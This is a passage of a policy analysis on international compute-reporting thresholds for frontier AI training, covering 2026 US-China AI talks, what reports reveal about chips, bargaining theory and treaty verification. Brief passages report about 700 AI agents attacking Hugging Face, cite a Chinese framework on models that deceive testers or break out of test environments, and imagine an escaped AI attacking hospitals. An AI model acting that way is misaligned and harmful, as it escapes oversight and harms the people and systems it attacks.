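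A smaller group of states would learn fairly little by setting its own reporting threshold. The EU already requires notice at 10^25 FLOP from any developer that sells a model there, and California collects reports from the American companies that train the largest models. The group would mainly gain reports on models that companies keep for internal use, and its governments could test the forms and the method for counting compute before asking a rival to use them.

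Supporters can point to governments that adopted numbers set by groups they didn't belong to. Hong Kong adopted the APP measure for computers, and China accepted the missile regime's threshold. Once companies and officials know how to work with a number, other governments save effort by using it too.

The case against starting this way is that China would see the number as part of the campaign over chips. Largely the same governments restrict chip exports by TPP. A training report lists the number and type of chips in a cluster, so American officials could use a Chinese report to work out whether the developer had obtained banned chips or how good China's own had become, and then adjust their export controls. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that this was the agreement's purpose, even if the G7 had meant it only for safety.

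An early number would also be hard to renegotiate, because members would have written it into their laws and companies would have built their procedures around it. China would be invited to sign rather than negotiate, much as it was with the missile regime, and that approach led to years of argument about what China's promise covered.

These objections apply much more to the number and the contents of the report than to the method of counting. A published method for adding up FLOP reveals nothing about anyone's chips and commits no government to a threshold. If like-minded states start with the method and leave the number provisional until China has had a chance to negotiate it, they gain practical experience with little diplomatic harm. If they first fix a threshold and a form that requires hardware details, they will probably get a working system among themselves but make it harder to extend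 to China, whose reports they most want.

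## What do the main governments want from a reporting threshold?

No major government appears to have publicly proposed a shared compute threshold. The best guide to what each would want is its own law and its general statements about AI. The United States wants warning of dangerous incidents and rejects limits on its developers. China wants equal treatment and objects to measures that would stop it catching up. The EU would want to protect the stricter rules it already has. Most other states have no developer large enough to reach such a threshold, and mainly ask for information and access to the technology.

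### The May summit and the September talks

The White House's fact sheet on President Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing lists aircraft orders, farm exports and new boards for trade and investment. It doesn't mention AI, though the two sides had discussed it. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think such talks would be happening if China were ahead. He wanted to start from American practices and values and "roll those out to the world". The leaders considered an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

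Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks China has a real incentive to agree on practices for misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lee points to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic had released to a limited group. China at first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying it access. Later it began to worry that American companies could build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

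By September relations over AI had worsened. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, which China denied. Twelve days later Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent called more transparency between the two leading AI powers "very important", The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said American export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussions.

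China did not immediately endorse the proposal. Its state news agency, Xinhua, called the talks "frank, in-depth and constructive" but announced no agreement on notification, according to Khaama Press. The next day, Bessent spoke of an "incident line" and said the two sides would try to agree on the leading dangers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He named uncontrollable AI agents and attackers who don't work for any state.

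The two governments announced the channel on 26 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, along with an AI dialogue to be continued in November (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They described the dialogue differently. China's Ministry of Commerce said that He and Bessent would lead it and had already held the first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The US administration said the inaugural talks would be in November (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The Americans named the dialogue after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*), but kept "AI" in its own name for the dialogue.

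### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these topics. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents it would cover or what the recipient of an alert should do, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

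On 16 November, two days before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. The new rule also covers chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely. According to a Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, therefore also heads a department that helped write the chip restrictions. Even if the Americans keep chips off the agenda, Chinese officials can hardly ignore them when deciding what to disclose.

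At the summit Trump told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Perhaps he objects more to rules from international bodies than to a bargain between two leaders, but he has not explained the difference.

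There appears to be no public account of a separate November session of the dialogue. Neither government appears to have publicly mentioned a compute figure that year. The planned exchange on testing could eventually need such a figure, because the two sides would have to decide which models count as advanced.

### What the United States would be agreeing to

The incident channel and a compute threshold would give China different information. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can act on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An incident channel could have alerted China to such an attack once it had begun. A compute report could have shown months earlier that OpenAI was training a large model, but not what the model would later do.

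The American government finds incident notices easier to accept because they require disclosure only after something has gone wrong. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A reporting threshold would be compatible with that, but he also said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Even a short report would reveal a little about American programmes to China.

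A threshold would also require a new federal reporting requirement to replace the one Trump revoked. Bessent has said that AI companies must take responsibility for their own systems and "can slow down anytime they want to". This suggests that the administration would rather hold companies liable for harm than collect reports on their plans. Its strongest reason to accept a threshold would be to get Chinese reports in return. Trump claims a lead of at least a year over China, and official Chinese figures would help his government check that.

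### What China objects to

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development of the most advanced models. He combined this proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, including a ban on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry dismissed such calls to pace development as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reports. Its reply on 14 September condemned threat narratives and "vicious competition". In an interview with The Indian Express, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, does not treat that reply as a position on any particular way of slowing down.

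The Straits Times reported in September that Beijing takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Beijing would therefore have less reason to object to a duty only to report than to a threshold that later triggered a review, a delay or a permit requirement. It would also want to know how the United States could use the reports against China's chip supply.

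Chinese officials have described many of the same dangers as Western researchers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee called TC260, covers models that improve themselves, deceive the people testing them or break out of test environments. Zhao says it recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is guidance and gives no outside evaluator a legal right to follow a training run. The Interim Measures, which are binding, let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service. China's government can therefore already demand information about some models' training, but passing part of it to Washington would be harder.

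China's foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules and might have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States rejects AI regulation through international bodies. The two governments could therefore agree on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not on where to send the reports.

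### What the EU wants

The EU wants advance notice of the largest models and the power to make their developers reduce the risks, and it has written both into the AI Act. It also wants some of this information to be public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The US and Chinese governments would probably prefer confidential reports.

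A shared threshold of 10^25 FLOP would match the EU's own, and one of 10^26 would add no work for developers that already notify the Commission. The EU would also gain information about models that companies never sell in Europe. But developers could treat a short report at 10^26 as the international standard and press the EU to drop its stricter duties at 10^25. The EU would therefore want the agreement to say that members may set stricter rules domestically.

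### States without frontier developers

Most countries would have nothing to report at any of the thresholds in national law. They want wealthier countries to help developing ones build their AI skills and infrastructure, as a UN resolution of July 2024 shows most clearly. China proposed the resolution, more than 140 countries sponsored it, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote and with American support.

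China has since offered much of what these states ask for. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries help with AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran reports that at a later summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies, he proposed a shared cloud platform and a community for open-source AI. A reporting threshold on its own offers none of this, so governments that want access may have little interest in one unless the same agreement includes training, computing time or technical help.

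Smaller states have a stronger interest in information. The incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing. If an escaped AI system attacked hospitals in a third country, that country would learn nothing through the channel unless one of the two passed on the warning. With a common secretariat, smaller states could at least see how many very large training runs there were, much as small countries without spy satellites received the Stockholm inspectors' reports.

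Some of these states host data centres for foreign companies, and reporting could lose them customers or their own supply of chips. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model on American-designed chips rented in a data centre in Southeast Asia. If the host government reports the training run, it shows American officials where Chinese companies are getting their computing power, just after the United States has tightened its rules on remote access. An agreement would have to state whether the developer's country or the host reports the run, because otherwise each could leave it to the other.

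### What a report gives away

A rival can learn a good deal from a total and two dates. Suppose a Chinese developer reports a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP that took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Dividing one by the other gives an average speed of about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. With H100-class chips at 40% utilisation,

number of chips = 2.3 × 10^19 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 58,000.

If utilisation is between 20% and 60%, the range is about 39,000 to 116,000 chips. American officials could compare this with their export records. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Bessent says they have ordered few (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If so, the developer must have used older stock or chips that were smuggled, rented or made in China.

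Dates are also commercially sensitive, because a notice several weeks before training begins lets competitors estimate when to expect the next model. A foreign intelligence service can use a location to identify which data centre to watch, infiltrate or, in a war, attack.

Negotiators can reduce these drawbacks by asking for less information. If the report states only that a run has passed 10^26 FLOP and leaves out the exact total, the dates and the site, nobody can calculate the number of chips. At a discussion on 6 October, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, proposed a similar approach to incidents. He suggested "selective sharing" of limited information before any detailed disclosure rules, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). At the same event James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected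 arms control as a model for now, partly because governments lack the data for such negotiations. Short reports could start to supply those data, but governments would have to agree to the reports while they still had little data to negotiate with.

### How the cost changes with the number

Even a yes-or-no report reveals something, and how much depends on what outsiders already believe. Suppose they think there is a probability *p* that a country has trained a model above the threshold. In information theory, the average amount they learn from a truthful answer, measured in bits, is

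*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 puts an American company above 10^26 FLOP. If outsiders are 99% sure that the United States has passed that level, they learn only 0.08 bits on average from being told whether it has. If they think China is as likely as not to have passed it, they learn a full bit, about twelve times as much. The probabilities are illustrative, but they show why the same duty could make China give up more secrecy than the United States. A Chinese statement that there was nothing to report would be just as revealing as a report, because it would confirm that the chip controls were holding China's developers back.

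A bare notice at 10^25 FLOP might therefore be easier for China to accept than one at 10^26. Several Chinese developers have probably passed the lower threshold by now, so admitting it would reveal little. But more models would need a notice, and a series of notices would show how fast a country's programme is growing. The table sets out what each threshold would probably mean if states asked for one short notice per model.

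| Threshold | United States | China | EU | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Notices for many models | Many notices, but little secrecy lost by the first | Same number as its own law | Notices from a few companies at most |
| 10^26 FLOP | Notices for leading models, which rivals already assume are this large | Reveals whether its developers have caught up in scale | No new duty for models it already covers | Probably none for now |
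| 10^27 FLOP | Possibly a few notices, or none yet | Probably none, which would surprise nobody | Very little new information | None |

A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would place little burden on any government at first because it would cover almost no training runs. The burden would increase as training runs grew, and the United States would probably be the first to report.

China's leaders might also see an advantage in reporting. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. If they achieved this with much less training compute, the reports would show how efficient Chinese developers were, but also that limiting chips had not prevented China from catching up. Beijing could welcome the prestige but fear that Washington would respond with stricter controls.

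### Military and intelligence models

Governments usually exempt their own security work from AI rules. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. The Act covers systems that also have civilian uses, and military systems that are later used for other purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Commission could not promise other countries reports on, say, a French defence project.

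Other AI agreements and rules also leave gaps for military use. The UN resolution on helping developing countries applies only to non-military AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the United States and the EU have signed, leaves out national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security. China's Interim Measures don't exempt the armed forces by name, but they don't cover models that are never offered to the public.

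The United States and China have at least begun to discuss military uses. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that their countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Even in Bessent's version, the leaders accepted a principle about using AI that requires neither government to disclose what it has built. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were helping to weaken the text on autonomous weapons.

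For now, a military exemption might weaken a reporting agreement only slightly. As far as outsiders know, private companies carry out the largest training runs, and armed forces adapt the resulting models. The company would still report the original training, because the model also has civilian customers. The military's additional training would usually be small by comparison.

The exemption would become more damaging if governments began to train large models themselves, or hired companies to train models only for defence. A government could hide a run by classifying it as a defence project, so rivals could no longer conclude from the absence of a report that no large run had taken place. They would have to assume that each state might be doing its most advanced work in secret, which is the fear that a reporting agreement is supposed to reduce.

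Nuclear inspections offer a partial solution. Under the standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as fuel for a submarine. It must tell the agency about the withdrawal and keep it informed of the material's total quantity and composition, but it doesn't have to reveal classified details of the project. States could likewise report one annual compute total for all exempt training. A state with three secret runs of 2 × 10^26 FLOP each would report 6 × 10^26 FLOP, without giving their dates, locations or purposes.

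The total would still reveal the scale of the military programme, which may be what a government most wants to hide. Broad bands, such as "between 10^26 and 10^27", would reveal less. If a state refused to give even a band, other states could use its reports to follow its commercial developers, but not as a full account of its AI work.

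## When can states with different interests accept the same number?

States can agree on a reporting threshold if there is at least one number that every state prefers to having no agreement. They may still disagree about which number to choose. After signing, each state must also gain more from reporting honestly than from withholding reports. Most theory about these problems comes from economists and political scientists who studied trade, arms control and the environment.

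### An imaginary example with four states

A state may object to a low threshold because its developers would have to disclose too many projects, and to a high one because it would learn too little about other states' projects. It therefore has a range of thresholds it can accept. The four states in this table and their ranges are imaginary.

| State | Lowest threshold it accepts | Highest threshold it accepts |
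|---|---|---|
| A | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| B | 10^25.5 (about 3.2 × 10^25) | 10^27 |
| C | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| D | 10^26.5 (about 3.2 × 10^26) | 10^28 |

They can all accept the same number only if

highest minimum ≤ lowest maximum.

For A, B and C, the highest minimum and the lowest maximum are both 10^26, so that is the only threshold that suits all three. Adding D raises the highest minimum to 10^26.5, but the lowest maximum is still A's 10^26, so no threshold suits all four.

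D could agree with B or C on any number from 10^26.5 to 10^27. A and D are the only pair with no number both would accept. Whenever a group with ranges like these has no number that all its members would accept, at least two of them share no acceptable number, so a mediator can look for that pair instead of trying to satisfy everyone at once.

A, B and C could adopt 10^26 and leave D out. They would lose little if D trains few large models, but leaving D out would defeat the purpose if D is a leading AI power. They would have to adopt the number before D joined, because D could then block it under a consensus rule, as Underdal's law predicts.

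The other way is to compensate A, perhaps with chips or a share in joint research, until it accepts thresholds up to 10^26.5. That is then the only threshold all four states accept. But nobody else knows A's true limit, and A might have accepted 10^26.5 without compensation. Once governments know that reluctant states are compensated, they all have a reason to exaggerate their reluctance.

Compensation could also go to a state that is ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a treaty to restrain AI development and suggests that the weaker state could offer concessions to a leading state that would otherwise refuse to join. It calculates that even a state with an 80% chance of winning an AI race might gain by joining, under plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe.

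### Why round numbers attract agreement

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling explained that people in this position look for a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it.

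He thought focal points mattered in open bargaining too. A car dealer who gives $2,507.63 as his lowest price is almost asking the customer to knock off the $7.63. Similarly, if a negotiator retreats from 10^26 to 8 × 10^25, the new number gives the other side no reason to expect the retreat to end there. The other side can more easily believe that 10^26 is the negotiator's limit. An earlier agreement can also serve as a focal point, even if it was written for a different purpose.

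Drafters of AI rules clearly like round numbers. The training compute limits in the complete proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare are all whole powers of ten, as are the main thresholds in national law. But these drafters were not bargaining with rivals. Rivals or competitors who did bargain often settled on less round figures, such as the Stockholm agreement's 13,000 troops or CoCom's limit of 48 for computers. A focal point such as a round number probably helps most when negotiators have no strong reason to prefer one nearby number to another.

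Powers of ten are also far apart. If A, B, C and D agreed on 10^26.5, which is about 3.16 × 10^26, their lawyers might want to round this to 3 × 10^26, which is slightly below D's minimum. The next power of ten, 10^27, would suit B, C and D, but they would have to compensate A for accepting ten times its original maximum instead of about three times. Since 10^25 and 10^26 are both round and already in law, states can't use roundness to choose between them.

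### Choosing among several workable numbers

Suppose C would accept a threshold as low as 10^25.5. A, B and C could then agree on any threshold from 10^25.5 to 10^26. A might prefer the lower end because it would receive more reports, and C the upper end because it would send fewer. All three would prefer any threshold in this range to no agreement, but raising or lowering it within the range would help one state and hurt another.

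Economists call a set of such options a Pareto frontier. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that governments negotiating over international communications mainly disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose. In his account, better information or stronger institutions would not have resolved this, and the outcome depended largely on national power.

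Krasner found that governments created common rules for the radio spectrum, where none of them could settle the matter alone, but not for observing the earth from satellites (remote sensing), where power was very uneven and they disagreed on basic principles. Two countries that broadcast on the same frequency can drown each other out, whereas a country with satellites can photograph its neighbours without their help. AI training is more like remote sensing in this respect, because a state can train a large model whatever its rivals do. The leading states can therefore do without an agreement more easily than countries with interfering radio stations could.

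### Why a lasting agreement is harder to reach

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) argues that governments cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. But if a deal will last for decades, each side also has more reason to hold out for slightly better terms, because it would benefit from them for so long.

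In his model, two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Under either deal they share a yearly benefit of 1. One state would get a share *x* under the deal it prefers and a smaller share *y* under the other. Until one gives in, they suffer yearly costs of *c*₁ and *c*₂ from having no agreement. Both discount future benefits at a yearly rate *r*, which is low if they care a lot about the future. When neither gives in at once, the average wait is

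(*x* − *y*) ÷ [*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*))].

Fearon gives an example in which the whole benefit is at stake (*x* = 1, *y* = 0), each state's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10%. The average wait is one year, and the states reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. At a discount rate of 2%, the formula gives an average wait of five years, because the better deal would be worth more to the states in the long run and another year's delay would matter less.

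These waits come from the model's least efficient outcomes. In others, one state gives in immediately. The model also allows only two deals, whereas a compute threshold could take many values. Fearon admits that bargaining theory has no clear answer when states can keep making new offers. He thinks a focal point could speed up agreement in some cases.

When states don't know how much the lack of an agreement hurts each other, the one that suffers less shows this by holding out longer, so talks can drag on even when both sides want a deal. In Fearon's account, governments that expect everyone to cheat have no reason to bargain hard, because the terms won't matter. A long argument over whether to set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 would therefore suggest that both sides expected to honour the result.

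### Agreements that members have reason to keep

A state that gives in too much may later be tempted to cheat. Fearon's model can show by how much. Suppose that cheating ends cooperation for good, and that a state gets *z* a year from honest cooperation, *a* while it cheats undetected, and −*c* once cooperation ends. It has no reason to cheat if the others would detect it within

ln[(*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* − *z*)] ÷ *r* years.

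With illustrative values of 1.5 for *a*, 0.2 for *c* and 10% for *r*, a state that gets half the yearly benefit will stay honest if cheating is detected within 5.3 years. If it gets only a fifth of the benefit, the limit is 2.7 years. A threshold that gives one state little benefit therefore needs faster checks than a threshold that suits every state.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the economist Scott Barrett's 2003 argument that environmental treaties work when their own terms give countries a reason to join and comply. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. Staying out therefore became more expensive as more countries joined.

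Some AI proposals copy this idea. Trager and others propose that states meeting international standards restrict trade in AI products with states that don't. Scholefield and colleagues, who describe this plan, consider trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the most promising incentives, ahead of joint research. Trade pressure could work on a medium-sized country that imports its models and chips, but much less well on the United States or China. For those two, the simplest incentive is access to the other members' reports, which a state would lose if it stopped sending its own.

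Gan applies Barrett's test to an agreement under which two rivals pause AI development. In the paper's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that succeeds at 3.2. If monitors catch a cheat in time, the payoff falls back to 1.0. The chance of being caught must therefore be at least

1 − (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

Both countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring that achieves this. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the country that is behind could catch up faster by cheating. It would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 after two years, leaving the other country much less time to notice and respond. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months, or after 25.5 months if both countries also carry out verified safety research. Gan chose the payoffs for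 illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. The example shows how an agreement both sides initially want to keep can stop being worth keeping even if neither breaks it.

### Two tiers

Requiring less information at lower thresholds can widen the range of numbers that states accept. In the four-state example, D might reject 10^26 because a full report would reveal too much about its chips. It might accept a bare notice at 10^26 if detailed reports began only at 10^27. A would still learn early that a large model existed, and B and C already accept both numbers.

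Two thresholds are harder to negotiate than one because states must agree on two numbers and two reporting forms. A developer could also stop just below the upper threshold to avoid the longer report, as Russia was suspected of doing with the size of its military exercises.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that replaces the second number with a judgement. Training above one threshold would require audits of the model, its security and the company's management. Governments would have to pause development only if their AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk. States could therefore sign without agreeing in advance on how much compute is too much. But they would have to trust the institutes' judgement, and the paper describes model testing as an immature science. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold, and many governments would want to do that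 themselves.

### A neutral recipient

A state that won't report to a rival might report to an international secretariat that publishes only totals or passes on warnings. D might then accept a lower threshold, because its notices would reveal less to the other three.

However, states join to learn about their rivals, and the more the secretariat withholds, the less they learn. They would also have to trust its staff to keep secrets and to raise the alarm when necessary. Even the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, which has a technical body to coordinate monitoring, explicitly supports separate checks by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect each country to want to confirm for itself that the other is complying. Neutral reporting would probably work best for short notices, which contain little to leak or interpret.

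### The largest developers first

The United States and China could begin by exchanging reports and invite other states later. Two governments have fewer interests to reconcile than a larger group, and these two cover most of the training that matters. Scher and colleagues would give the two countries the first seats on an executive council and limit the number of states whose consent is needed for changes, so the agreement could adapt quickly.

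*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that imperfect coordination now is better than waiting for a perfect version, because institutions learn from practice. It adds that lasting arrangements often start small, growing from overlapping groups as trust builds. It acknowledges that rivalry makes states less willing to share thresholds and assessments, so the two countries with the most to exchange may be the least willing to begin.

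The number also depends on which states start the agreement. If B and D started alone, they could choose anything from 10^26.5 to 10^27, all of which A would reject. If A and B started, they would choose a number between 10^25.5 and 10^26, which D would reject. Founders who want others to join should therefore find out which numbers those states would accept before fixing their own.

### Waiting for named states

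A treaty can provide that it takes effect only after certain states have ratified it. No government then has to disclose its largest projects while its main rival discloses nothing. This could make a cautious state willing to sign first, since signing would commit it to little until the others ratified.

If a treaty names the states that must ratify it, each of them can keep it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 listed countries. It opened for signature in 1996 and has still not taken effect, because some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A state whose ratification becomes indispensable can also demand more in return. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed Russia's ratification to take effect after the United States rejected it, and Russia ratified in 2004 after the EU agreed to support its entry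 into the World Trade Organization.

A short list of required states reduces the danger. For AI reporting, the United States and China might be enough, and the list could include the EU if its members wanted a guarantee that others would not set the number without them. Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential to their treaty, but don't include a rule that delays it until both join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests a related rule for moving to later phases. If unanimity seems unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group of signatories whose agreement is enough.

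### Trial periods

States may accept a number for three years that they would reject as a permanent threshold. This follows from Fearon's model, in which states settle sooner when a deal's benefits will not last as long. A three-year trial would also give governments their first real evidence about how many reports a threshold produces and how much those reports reveal.

Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement that limits training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The proposal borrows from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and left specific controls for later.

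A known end date gives developers an incentive to wait. Finke warns that companies expecting a limit to lapse could spend the final years preparing for a burst of training. A reporting duty would create a weaker incentive, because few companies would delay a valuable model for months to avoid reporting it. The greater risk is that the trial ends during a political quarrel. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two countries extended it just before it expired, but Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since ended without a replacement.

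### Exit clauses

A government takes less risk by joining an agreement it can leave. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that most let members withdraw, often if "extraordinary events" have endangered their supreme interests. For AI, he suggests four months' notice. He reasons that a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to compete, and members would need to be free to respond by the time it had built a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about four months. Roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in a study he cites have longer notice periods.

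The same clause lets a state collect its rivals' reports and leave before it has to send an important one of its own. A run like the 100-day example in the previous section could begin the day after the notice period ended. An agreement could partly prevent this by requiring a departing state to report any run it had started or planned before leaving, although the other states could hardly enforce that duty afterwards.

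States also disagree about whether an exit is valid. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but some members, including the United States, still consider the country bound by it. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred members from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years. A similar rule would let an AI agreement produce some reports before any state could leave, but it would make joining riskier.

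Finke would drop the exit clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and allowed no withdrawal for about 14 years. Japan gave notice that it would withdraw near the end of that period. The case for an exit clause is stronger for a reporting duty, because a reluctant member could stay and send false reports, which would be worse for the others than if it left openly.

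### Is reporting easier to agree than a limit?

The usual argument is that reporting must be easier to agree on than a ban because developers can carry on training, so no country loses ground by complying. Several jurisdictions already attach reporting duties to compute thresholds, whereas no proposed international ban has come close to adoption. Ansari argues that the revoked US order showed that officials can administer such reports, even if nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be when a developer was determined to deceive. The claim that officials can administer them is itself somewhat generous, since the Commerce Department never finalised its rule.

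A reporting duty also offers less in return. Suppose, as an invented variation on Gan's example, that two states value honest reporting at 1.2, no agreement at 1.0, and receiving the other's reports while hiding their own at 1.3. The chance of being caught would have to be at least

1 − (1.2 − 1.0) ÷ (1.3 − 1.0) ≈ 33%,

about the same as for the pause. But each state now gains only 0.2 from the agreement instead of 1.5, so it would pay much less for monitoring. There would be less urgency to conclude the talks, too. In Fearon's formula, smaller stakes shorten the wait, but a smaller cost of having no agreement lengthens it.

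The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness required to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan cites this argument but leaves that risk out of the model, which includes only the resources that monitoring uses. The risk may be the main drawback of a reporting agreement, because a state would reveal its progress without getting any restraint from its rival in exchange.

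The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit before they agreed to exchange figures. Their interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers without stating how many each side had, which was possible because satellites could count missile silos. The Soviet Union supplied official data on its strategic forces only for a later treaty, in 1979. Satellites can't count training operations, so states that accepted a limit on training compute would have to declare their figures from the start as well as restrain their training. Reporting alone is therefore the smaller request for AI, but a government that fears disclosure more than it fears a rival's next model could reasonably refuse a reporting duty and still consider a limit that also bound its rival.

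States also find it easier to agree to report than to do it. The Paris Agreement lets countries choose their own emission targets and requires them to submit new ones every five years. Finke notes that the latest targets were due in February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted theirs by September.

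## Could one state check another's reports?

A state could mislead its partners by giving a false figure for a training run or by leaving the run out. An inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. To check for omissions, the inspector must rule out other large runs at both known and hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in the same way, and treats hidden sites as a separate task from undeclared work at known ones.

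If states only had to report that a run had passed 10^26 FLOP, omissions would matter much more than wrong figures. A state that declares 2 × 10^26 for a run that used 3 × 10^26 has still revealed that the model exists. A false figure does the most harm near the threshold, where it can hide the run.

Even domestic regulators can't yet independently check the compute totals that developers report. Ansari found that the EU's rules and the revoked US order both relied on developers' own calculations.

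### Checking a declared figure

The main method is compute accounting, which compares the computing time available at a site with the time that declared work would need. The inspector counts chip-hours, the unit in which the industry sends its bills, and then calculates

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation).

Suppose 100,000 H100s run for 90 days, for a total of 216 million chip-hours, and the developer declares one run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour with 16-bit numbers, the format assumed here. At 50% utilisation, the declared run would use 111 million chip-hours. The developer must explain the other 105 million with other work, such as smaller training runs or answering customers' requests.

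The weak point is utilisation. Baker and colleagues advise inspectors to assume a high value, because a developer that beat the assumed efficiency would gain computing time that nobody could trace. But this can make an honest, inefficient developer look guilty. If the developer in the example reached only 30%, its run took 185 million chip-hours. The inspector's formula accounts for only 111 million, and the missing 74 million would be enough for a second run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers become more efficient, though they recognise that rivals might refuse to transfer the technology this would require.

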